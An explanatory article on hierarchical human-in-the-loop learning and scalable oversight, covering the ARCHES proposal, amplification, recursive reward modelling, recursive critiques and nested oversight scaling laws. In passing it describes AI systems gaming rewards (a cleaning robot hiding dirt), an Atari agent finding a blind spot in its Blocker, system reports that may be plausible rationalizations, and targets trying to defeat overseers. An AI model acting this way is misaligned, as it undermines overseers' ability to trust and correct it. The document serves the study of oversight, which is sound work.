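# Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning: human feedback through layers of AI systems

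## What Critch and Krueger proposed in 2020

Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning (HHL) is a proposal for training and running AI systems in levels. The lowest level does the work, and each higher level supervises the one below it. Lower systems send questions upward, and people answer them at one or more levels. HHL is meant to address a shortage of human attention, since a person can check what one slow system does but not what a thousand fast ones do. This is part of a general problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems well when people have too little time or ability to check everything the systems do.

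The name HHL comes from Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examines how technical AI research might raise or lower the risk that AI causes human extinction. ARCHES covers twenty-nine research directions, giving a motivation, some existing work and possible harmful side effects for each. HHL is Direction 17 and takes up about two pages, so much of what follows comes from the work cited there.

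### Several systems, one stakeholder

ARCHES treats the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and sorts cases by the number of human stakeholders and the number of systems. In single/multi delegation, one stakeholder delegates to several systems. The report also separates three abilities people need: comprehension (understanding the systems), instruction (telling them what to do), and control (keeping or regaining command of the situation when the first two fail). HHL belongs to single/multi instruction.

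Critch and Krueger treat AI systems as separate units if they run on separate hardware or virtual machines and communicate much more internally than with one another. Instructing several units takes more than writing good instructions for each one, because units that follow their own instructions can still interfere with one another. Critch and Krueger suggest that a designer could add a coordinator, a unit that takes no action in the world and only exchanges messages with the others. They point to an existing formalism for the problem, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, in which several decision-makers share one goal but each sees only part of the situation.

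A single stakeholder can be a whole institution if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. A company that meets this condition still counts as single/multi even if a hundred employees answer questions from its AI systems. ARCHES leaves open when an institution should be treated this way.

### Questions that travel upward

The process starts when a system low in the hierarchy lacks the information or training to make a decision safely. It passes the question to the level above, a step usually called escalation. A system there may answer it or escalate it again. People may answer only the questions that reach the highest level, or questions at most or all levels.

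Critch and Krueger favoured having people at most levels of the hierarchy, rather than one person overseeing many systems. Their stated research goal asks for a hierarchy compatible with real-time human oversight at each level. The idea of a single supervisor is common in more recent writing about AI agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), for example, describes one supervisor with a fleet of agents and treats oversight as rationing that person's attention.

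Their first reason is employment, since more human roles in the hierarchy mean fewer people displaced by machines. The second is that these roles reduce what ARCHES calls human enfeeblement, if they keep valuable human abilities in use. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) supports keeping people involved where this preserves expertise that later work will need, but also supports handing over more where that frees people to learn something more valuable. In one of its cases, two learning histories leave people equally accurate without help, at 68%, but able to catch different failures of the AI, so the better way to divide the next work between people and AI is different for each history. A job at a node of the hierarchy therefore does not by itself preserve the skill that matters there, noticing that particular system's mistakes.

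Critch and Krueger's most developed reason is legal. Laws and workplace norms already cover hierarchies of responsibility, so a person at each node could apply them to the AI system through feedback, and could do the same with company policies. This would work partly because of what ARCHES calls the "punishability" of these individuals, who would be held responsible for failing to instruct their systems according to safety guidelines. Critch and Krueger concede that this might feel daunting to the people concerned, but think the tradeoff could well be worthwhile. Multi-agent systems do not provide such accountability on their own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) finds that they lack mechanisms for enforcing responsibility and monitoring.

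ARCHES compares the structure to auditing. California requires charities with gross revenue of $2 million or more a year to have an independent accountant audit their financial statements annually. If the state's tax board tried to audit every company itself, it would be overwhelmed by the volume of information. Auditing firms stand between the board and the companies, and the arrangement scales because the economy can always add more firms. The analogy suits a hierarchy with people at most levels, since people staff the firms. It fits the upward flow of questions less well, because an auditor inspects the books on a schedule whether or not the company has doubts about them, while escalation depends on the lower system to raise the matter.

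Direction 16, a companion proposal on interpretable hierarchical reporting, addresses inspection. It draws on the example of a chief executive with thousands of employees, who meets a few managers, reads their summaries, asks for detail where she wants it and decides the few questions they defer to her. AI systems in "middle management" would write such reports for people and for other AI systems, and would keep records of their communications for people to inspect. HHL needs this work because people cannot usefully answer a system's question unless they understand its situation. Critch and Krueger admit that nobody knows how to ensure that such reports reflect what the systems did rather than offer plausible rationalizations.

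### An illustration with numbers

Direction 16 also contains the main argument for hierarchy: the amount of supervision grows exponentially with the number of levels. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose that 1,000 working systems ask 10,000 questions an hour. Above them are supervising levels of 100, 10 and 1 systems, and each level passes up a tenth of the questions it receives.

| Supervising level | Questions received per hour | Answered there | Passed up | Wrong answers, at 1% |
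|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 systems | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 10 systems | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| 1 system | 100 | 90 | 10 | about 1 |

A person at the top gets 10 questions an hour, which leaves a manageable six minutes for each. The levels below answer the other 9,990, and if 1% of those answers are wrong, about 100 errors an hour go unseen. The person cannot find them by answering the 10 questions more carefully, because each error comes from a system that classified the question as one it could answer alone. With a fourth supervising level and ten times as many working systems, the person would still get 10 questions an hour, but the unseen errors would rise to about 1,000.

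Putting a person at each supervising node would take 111 people. Each node receives 100 questions an hour, so a person who read all of them would have 36 seconds for each. A person who spent six minutes on each could check ten of the 90 answers that the node's system gives. If all 111 people did this, choosing answers at random and never missing a mistake, they would find about 11 of the 100 errors. Having people at most levels means that a much larger share of answers gets checked, but it is still a sample, and the usefulness of the checking depends a good deal on which answers people look at.

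### The work it builds on

ARCHES takes its technical starting points from reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. This becomes difficult when the reward has to come from a person. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can provide that judgement for every training example. If the reward is instead based on something easier to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, the robot can earn it by hiding the mess.

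This problem is a shortage of time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses the 2016 account of scalable oversight alongside a 2022 account by Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. HHL mainly addresses the shortage of time. Placing people at most levels would require scaling up human oversight, and the 2026 paper reports no known literature on how to do that for large volumes of AI output.

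ARCHES takes up semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a framework that Amodei and colleagues offer. The system is judged on every episode but sees its reward on only a small fraction of them, so it must learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward, and under what conditions. The cleaning robot might find that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that looking for dirt is easier and still useful. Hiding dirt under the rug would break the link between the signal and the real reward, so a robot that depends on the link has a reason to leave it intact. Amodei and colleagues suggest a first test on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward shown on a random 10% of episodes.

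The version closest to HHL lets the system choose when to ask for its reward. This is a form of active learning, in which the learner selects which examples people label so that it can reach high accuracy with few labels. The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, as *LLM on a Budget* (2025) explains. If p is the probability that a classifier gives to its most likely answer, its uncertainty is 1 − p. A classifier that gives equal probability to four categories has an uncertainty of 0.75 and should ask, while one that gives 0.98 to a single category has an uncertainty of 0.02 and will not, even if it is wrong. The reliability of an escalation rule built this way is therefore limited by how well the system estimates its own confidence.

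Amodei and colleagues also discuss hierarchical reinforcement learning. A top-level agent chooses a few broad actions and delegates each to a sub-agent, which may delegate again. Each agent rewards the ones below it for completing their part, so sparse reward at the top becomes frequent reward at the bottom. They note that sub-agents may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals, much as that agent may fail to serve the person's. HHL also passes questions up the hierarchy and adds people to answer them. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, two training schemes from the same period, instead use AI help to extend what a person can demonstrate or judge.

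*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for a person to intervene in a system's learning without knowing how the system works inside. A "protocol program" sits between the learner and its environment, and the person can use it to block actions, change rewards or alter what the learner observes. The paper proves that even rough human knowledge helps. Suppose a person's estimates of the long-run value of each action are never off by more than β. If the program blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate, it never blocks the best action, and no action it permits is more than 4β worse than the best.

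In the paper's test on a simplified version of the video game Pong, the protocol stopped the paddle from exceeding a speed limit. An unprotected learner eventually performed almost as well, but its total score over 400,000 actions was around five times worse. A program did the blocking in place of a person. A more basic problem for HHL is that a learner that has no information about the protocol cannot send the person informative queries, a limitation Abel and colleagues acknowledge. They also left extending the protocol to several interacting agents for later work.

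In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used human supervisors and measured how much of their time this took. ARCHES recommends their discussion of scalability as a model for other authors. A person watched a new agent play an Atari game for about four hours and blocked every action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as steering the Pong paddle too near the bottom of the screen. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and replace the person. This is in effect a small hierarchy, with one AI supervisor between the person and the agent. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, it cut their rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An early Road Runner Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent, with no person watching, found a spot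 at the top of the screen where the Blocker did not recognise the danger.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or roughly four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ would rise to about 100,000 and the same training would take 110 days. Supervising a better-behaved agent therefore takes more human time, because the person waits longer for each useful example. They estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game.

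Critch and Krueger suggest, among other remedies, a form of escalation in which the agent calls the person only when it nears danger or enters unfamiliar territory. This would prevent every catastrophe only if the algorithm that decides when to call never missed a new kind of catastrophe. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most later systems in robotics leave the human operator to monitor the robot and decide when to step in. Its own design has a learning agent decide when intervention is needed and keeps human takeover as a backstop.

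### How the direction could fail

Critch and Krueger list four ways in which progress on HHL could fail to reduce existential risk. An institution might put too few people in the hierarchy, to move faster or avoid accountability. The systems might be too hard for their overseers to understand, if work on reporting has lagged or the institution has not applied it. The people in the hierarchy might not care enough to think about catastrophes that have never happened. Or they might worry about such catastrophes but feel uncomfortable saying so.

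The danger of having too few people applies directly to the arrangement that ARCHES prefers. In the illustration above, a company that kept only the person at the top would save 110 salaries, and its machines would wait less often for an answer. Nothing in the technique prevents this, so the benefits for jobs, skills and legal accountability depend on institutions choosing to pay for them or being legally required to. The list omits systems that answer wrongly and never ask. ARCHES comes closest to addressing this problem in Direction 2, which is about getting AI systems to report their confidence accurately.

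The list follows a warning that hierarchical decision-making offers a clear route to more capable AI in general. A structure that lets a few people direct a thousand systems is useful to anyone who wants to run that many, whether or not they care about safety. Critch made a similar point in a November 2020 essay, where he scored existing research fields by how much they help existential safety. He gave accountability in machine learning 8 out of 10 and multi-agent reinforcement learning 2, because he thought the latter would most likely be used to help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines.

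## Experiments that trained systems through levels of human feedback

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling both appeared in late 2018, and both bring in AI helpers that have already learned smaller tasks.

### Answers built from smaller answers

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe how a person, H, can train a question-answering model, X. H breaks a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of X, and assembles an answer from their responses. They write Amplify^H(X) for the team of H and the copies. X then learns to predict the team's answers directly.

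At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones that X can answer. X learns to copy H's new answers too, and the cycle repeats. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it generates X's training data. If all goes well, X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The hierarchy disappears after training, and the finished model need not follow the steps that H used. ARCHES, by contrast, calls for levels that stay in place while the systems run, so that people can keep answering questions at those levels.

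Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks. In one, X received a rule that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number in that range, and had to say where a number ends up after up to 64 applications. Such a question can be split into smaller ones. For example, applying the rule eight times is the same as applying it four times and then four more times to the result. X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question.

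However, a hand-written program split the questions in these experiments. They therefore show that a model can learn stably from its own improving answers when the questions are split correctly. They give no evidence that people can split real questions well, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes having people split tasks as hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger AI to split them into parts that a human-level AI can easily judge.

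### Helpers for the judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict which outputs people prefer. An agent then trains by reinforcement learning on this model's rewards. The person does not have to watch every action, and the learning algorithm works out which actions led to a good result, a problem called credit assignment.

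The recursion begins when a person can no longer judge the output unaided. The person first trains an agent A₁ on a simple task, and A₁ then helps the person evaluate A₂, which is learning a harder one. In general, Aₖ₋₁ helps the person evaluate Aₖ. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Its helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so that the person can rate the book without reading all of it. The helpers only inform the person's rating and write none of the novel, whereas in iterated amplification their answers go into the answer that the model learns to give.

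The scheme assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions unless the answer comes with an explanation the person can check. They also compare the scheme to a company in which each manager evaluates the people below and the user can give feedback at every level, from individual employees to the chief executive. That is close to having people at most levels, the arrangement preferred in ARCHES, which Krueger later co-wrote. The person's share of the evaluation shrinks as the chain grows, but in the 2018 proposal the user still gives feedback at every step. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* nonetheless describes the scheme as removing people altogether after the first round.

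Splitting up an evaluation is risky because, if the helpers leave out one aspect of the output, the new agent may change that aspect in any direction without losing reward. Leike and colleagues also left open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent, a question that later proofs address.

### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) ran the fullest test of these ideas with human feedback. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words. A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated the process until a single summary covered the book. This produced a tree of tasks, usually with three levels above the passages.

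Labellers worked on single nodes of the tree. They either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or chose the better of two model summaries, and these choices were used to train a reward model. Each node was a separate learning episode, and no reward passed between nodes. If a passage summary omitted an important clue, its reward did not fall when the omission made the summary of the whole book worse. This design made feedback easy to collect, but it avoided the problem of credit assignment across levels.

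Dividing the work into a tree of smaller tasks saved labellers a lot of time. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time labellers spent on 100,000 labels would have been enough for at most 2,000 whole books.

The evaluation used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of the human summaries. Many of the model's summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

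Training only on the first subtree (the opening passages and the summary that combines them) worked about as well as training on the full tree. This could reduce labelling costs, but it also means that feedback from higher in the tree added little. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not establish why. One possible reason is that labellers agreed less with one another when working from incoherent summaries. Errors also compounded up the tree, and summaries of whole books scored lower than the output of any individual task.

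The labellers could do little about this because they judged each summary against its direct input, not the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A labeller one level up, who read that summary but not the chapter, would have had no reason to object and could have given a high rating to a summary that repeated the mistake. Even a careful judge at the top of such a tree can miss errors made lower down.

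Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the original text, which they thought might have reduced how much errors accumulated. They chose the simpler version partly because their models could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Current models can read far more, which largely removes this obstacle, but labellers who go back to the source still spend the time that the tree was meant to save.

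### An expert at two levels of a task

Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an expert should divide effort between the two levels of a learner. The high level chooses subgoals, such as "go to the elevator", and the low level chooses the individual actions to reach them. In their best-performing method, the learner first attempts the whole task, and if it succeeds the expert does nothing more. If it fails, the expert marks the right subgoal at each stage and goes through the learner's choices in order. If the learner chose the right subgoal but failed to reach it, the expert labels the individual actions for that subgoal and stops there. If the learner chose the wrong subgoal, the expert stops without labeling actions, because whatever the learner did after that choice is not worth correcting.

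Suppose a task has H₁ subgoals with H₂ actions each, and that each label and each check of whether the learner reached a subgoal takes one unit of effort. Labelling a complete run takes H₁ × H₂ units. The hierarchical method takes at most H₁ units for the subgoal labels, H₁ for the checks and H₂ for the actions within one subgoal. With ten subgoals of ten actions, that is at most 30 units instead of 100, and the bound on the total effort of learning falls in the same proportion. Both methods also check the outcome of every run, which adds the same amount to each.

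In a maze of 16 rooms with lava to avoid, this method approached 100% success in under 1,000 attempts, with much less expert effort than methods that did not use the hierarchy. The expert gave most of the low-level labels early and, once the learner could move between rooms, mainly corrected its choice of room. For the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Le and colleagues used a variant in which the expert labels only subgoals and the system learns the actions through reinforcement learning. A person could supply the sequence of four subgoals once, without being able to play the game.

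The saving depends on results being easy to inspect, which in these experiments meant looking at the final state. That is enough when all that matters is reaching the right door, but it would not catch a robot that reached the right state by a harmful route or hid the dirt instead of removing it.

Few studies since Le and colleagues' have used human feedback at more than one level. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* that studies of hierarchical learning had used human feedback at only one level, and that most hierarchies had just two levels. The first claim was too broad, because Le and colleagues had already used expert labels at both levels, and the OpenAI labellers had given feedback at every height of the book tree.

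A more recent exception is *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), which turns people's written specifications into separate rewards for choosing subgoals and for carrying them out. People guide both levels this way, but by giving instructions rather than by answering questions that come up during the work. The gap that Madison and colleagues identified has therefore narrowed, but there still seems to be no experiment in which people at several levels answer questions that the systems raise.

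### Dividing attention among many robots

Robots do raise their own requests in *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which deals with a large fleet and a few human supervisors. All the robots run the same learned policy, and whatever a person teaches one of them goes into training the policy for all. To compare ways of assigning people to robots, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort as

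(M / N) × R / (1 + T)

where M is the number of people, N the number of robots, R the total reward that the fleet earns and T the total time that people spend helping. If 10 people spend 999 time steps helping 100 robots that complete 5,000 tasks, with a reward of 1 for each, the return is 0.5. The same output with half the help would roughly double it.

Their algorithm gives each robot a priority score. Robots that are stuck and need a reset come first, then those that are unsure what to do, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, it reverses part of this order and leaves stuck robots idle, because resetting a robot that is about to fail again wastes time that a person could spend teaching.

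In simulation, 100 robots learned to walk or to turn a cube in one hand, with 10 fully trained AI agents standing in for human supervisors. The new algorithm achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. In a physical test, 4 robot arms pushed blocks with help from 2 people over the internet, and the algorithm's advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest one reason is that a person may choose freely between two equally good moves, which makes the robot uncertain about which to copy even though it needs no help. The formal model assumes that supervisors understand each robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots without delay.

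The fleet has only one level. Every request goes straight to the pool of supervisors, and no system answers another's requests or filters what people see. The experiment therefore tests ways to allocate the supervisors' attention, not hierarchy. An HHL system would face the same allocation problem at every level with people.

### Critics and assisted judges since 2025

Much recent work still uses AI to help a human judge but does not break the task into a tree of subtasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies mainly on debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that are hard to split, and divides the work by expertise. For example, a heart specialist may be unable to name a patient's disease but can still rule out the heart conditions, and a model can learn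 from such partial answers. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts the criteria behind written human critiques and applies them to data that nobody has critiqued, which improved reward models on seven benchmarks.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues ask whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether this remains true at higher levels. A first-order critic reads two answers to a question and gives a verdict. A second-order critic reads the two answers and two critiques of them, and so on. Unlike the book labellers, every critic can see all the material from the levels below.

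In the first experiment, 32 people filled all the roles. On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for second-order critiques and 94% for third-order ones. A second-order critique takes about as much work as five direct answers, but a majority vote among five answers reached only 82%. The second level helped less on other tasks. On an English reading test, accuracy was 60.9% with second-order critiques and 60.8% with a vote among first-order critiques that took similar total effort. Each test had 64 questions, so one question changes a score by 1.6 percentage points.

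Wen and colleagues then had people judge the work of two AI models, on questions where the models did better than the people.

| Task and AI model | AI alone | People alone | People judging AI answers | People judging AI critiques | People judging second-order AI critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
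| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who judged the AI's answers scored higher than the AI and higher than they did unaided. Most of their improvement came from seeing the AI's answers, since they outscored the AI by only 2 to 7 points. The highest level helped in one of four cases and hurt in the other three.

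When AI models filled every role, critiques often failed to improve on the original answers. When both inputs to a critique were wrong, the small model Gemma 2 9B still found the right answer in 13.6% of first-order critiques, but in only 4.8% of second-order and 2.7% of third-order critiques. These are 2024 models and current ones are much stronger, but errors could persist in the same way in any hierarchy whose upper levels mainly choose between conclusions from below.

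A good critic may also fail to convince the level above it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves problems and another critiques or supports the solutions before an AI judge. The critic's reward levelled off early in training. The researchers then rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. They take this as a sign that it is hard to convince the judge of the right answer.

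Human judges have a related weakness. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a GPT-4 model that was right 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people researched the model's claims online, and one group also had the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

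The largest recent test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), includes a method that resembles escalation. A model splits a question into subtasks and answers each several times. If its answers to a subtask agree, it shows them to the person as editable suggestions; otherwise, it leaves the subtask to the person. In the whole study, 416 people judged 3,957 items, including factual claims, possible deception and unsafe plans by AI agents.

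With this method, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the questions the model got wrong when it answered alone, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People's scores for recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison did not isolate the effect of the help itself. On one set of questions about culture, the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

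The same study gives a reason to keep people in the hierarchy. Human errors overlapped less with either AI model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.60), so a person is more likely than a second model to catch what the first one missed. A perfect rule for choosing between the unaided human answer and the AI's would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78.0%. But across the 260 configurations that Shi and colleagues tested, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Most of these rules relied on confidence, and the models' confidence was a poor guide to when they were wrong. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the better of the two models had stated higher confidence in the correct one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

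## Mathematical models of error across levels

Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow along a chain of agents trained by recursive reward modelling. They argued that if error accumulation were limited, one could make the case by induction that the whole chain is aligned, by showing that the first agent is aligned and that each aligned agent produces an aligned successor. Later mathematical work gives two seemingly opposed answers. Losses add up in a model of subtasks within one task, while the chances of success multiply in a model of overseers that vouch for stronger successors.

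### Judging an essay in pieces

Amodei and colleagues had considered hierarchical reinforcement learning a particularly promising approach to oversight. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) prove guarantees for a two-level version. Their example is a system that learns to write a long argumentative essay. A high-level policy (a rule for choosing actions) picks the arguments, and low-level policies write them out. People can reliably judge only pieces up to a certain length. Suppose an essay has ten arguments of 200 words each, and the limit is 200 words. A person can then reliably judge one written-out argument, or the outline of ten, but not the 2,000-word essay.

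Yan and Lipton measure failure by regret, the difference between the reward that the best possible system would earn and the reward that the learner earns. Over K practice essays, the total is

regret = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

where V* is the expected reward of the best system and V₁ to V_K are those of the learner as it improves.

A low-level policy trained only on the quality of its own text could write an eloquent paragraph that leaves the essay at a point from which the next argument does not follow. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus for reaching the goal that the high level has set, such as the essay so far plus an argument about cost. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so the whole essay can earn at most 2,000 from these rewards. The bonus is at least twice that, so good style cannot make up for missing the goal. The bonus also makes the high level's results more stable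 as the low-level policies learn, because the high level can plan as though they will reach every goal. The proof assumes that in every subtask, some policy reaches the goal with certainty within the length allowed.

Under these conditions, if people give numerical scores, they need to score only the pieces of an essay, without rating an outline or reading the whole essay. The algorithm adds up these scores to learn which sequences of arguments work. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, total regret is at most the sum of the regret in each subtask, plus a term for each subtask that grows with the square root of the number of times it comes up. With a standard learning algorithm, the bound on average regret per essay shrinks as 1/√K, so a hundred times as much practice cuts the bound to a tenth.

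Regret therefore adds up across subtasks instead of multiplying, which Yan and Lipton offer as a reply to the 2018 speculation. The reply is partial because Leike and colleagues were worried about AI helpers whose mistakes mislead the person judging, whereas here the person judges every piece accurately and without help. The sum can also have very many terms, because each combination of a possible draft and a possible next argument counts as a separate subtask unless the designer knows that some are equivalent, like identical rooms in a maze. The length limit applies only to the new piece, so the model leaves out the effort of reading the draft that the piece continues.

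### When people compare instead of scoring

Numerical scores are hard to give because a 7 for one argument has to mean the same as a 7 for another. Many systems learn instead from people's choices between two outputs, but Yan and Lipton prove that low-level comparisons are not always enough. Suppose the essay can argue from cost or from fairness. People can find the best cost paragraph by comparing cost paragraphs, and the best fairness paragraph by comparing fairness paragraphs. But their choices would be the same whether the best cost paragraph was worth 9 and the best fairness paragraph 3, or the other way round. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind would not show which argument to use, so someone may have to compare outlines as well.

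A person comparing outlines has to imagine the finished text. They can picture each argument as the current low-level policies would write it, which requires up-to-date knowledge of how good those policies are. Or they can picture each argument written perfectly, which is easier but overrates outlines that the current policies would handle badly. Yan and Lipton compare the two methods, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text. As the number of low-level comparisons N grows, the error that depends on N shrinks as N^(−1/2) if people judge by current ability and as N^(−1/4) if they imagine perfect writing. Halving that error therefore takes four times as many comparisons with the first method and sixteen times as many with the second.

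For HHL, this implies that people belong at the bottom of the hierarchy, where the pieces are short enough to judge, and sometimes also at the level that sets the goals. It does not support having a human only at the top. It supports having humans at most levels only under some conditions, because Yan and Lipton also find that high-level comparisons slow learning when low-level ones already provide enough information. Where high-level judgments are necessary, the people who make them need to know how well the level below performs, and Yan and Lipton suggest that AI assistance might provide this information. The proofs cover only feedback during training, so they do not apply to people who answer questions that a working system escalates.

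The guarantees also compare the learner only with the best system that pursues the same kinds of goals. If every available outline is weak, even a learner with no regret can only write the best essay that a weak outline allows. Given several candidate ways of setting goals, the algorithm can learn to do nearly as well as the best of them allows, but someone has to supply a good candidate. Yan and Lipton think this requirement is reasonable for tasks that people already break into parts, such as writing an essay from an outline. For a task that nobody has done before, choosing the goals may be the hardest part to supervise.

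### A chain of trusted overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption of a reliable judge and study overseers that are weaker than the systems they oversee. In their nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one. Unlike these successive models, the levels of an HHL system run at the same time, but in both cases a designer has to decide whether another level makes the whole system safer.

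Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game between an overseer and a target that tries to defeat oversight. They rate both sides with Elo scores, which come from chess. An overseer rated G beats a target rated H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer's probability of winning is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 0.76 when it leads by 200 points, and 0.91 when it leads by 400. Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as a target. Engels and colleagues also give it a general rating, which is its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They model the relation between general rating and each oversight-game rating as a straight line between two plateaus, one for models too weak to play the game and one for models that cannot play it any better. The slope of the line is the number of points a model gains at the game for each extra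 point of general rating.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that n steps all hold is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding a step makes each step easier, because the overseer and its target are closer in ability, but it also adds another chance to fail. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but 200 points below it at the oversight task. This could happen if hiding a fault is much harder than finding one. A single step then succeeds with probability 0.76.

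Adding a model halfway between them in general ability creates two steps. As a target, this model is 200 points weaker than the final one, so the first overseer leads it by 400 points and wins with probability 0.91. Once trusted, it is 200 points stronger than the first overseer at oversight, so it leads the final target by 400 points and also wins with probability 0.91. The product of the two probabilities is 0.83. With four steps, each succeeds with probability 0.95, but the product falls to 0.80.

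If the target is instead 400 points above the first overseer at the oversight task, added levels only hurt:

| Steps | Target 200 below: each step | Target 200 below: all steps | Target 400 above: each step | Target 400 above: all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Whether extra steps help depends on how often an overseer would beat a target of the same general ability. In the unfavourable case the two would be evenly matched, so even a tiny step succeeds no more than half the time. In the favourable case the overseer would win 97% of such games, so an extra step can improve the overall chance of success. When both slopes are 1, more than one step can help only if the overseer has the advantage at equal ability. As games become extremely hard for the target, the best number of steps approaches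 a limit of 0.0058 times the gap in general ability, or about 2 for a gap of 400 and 9 for a gap of 1,500.

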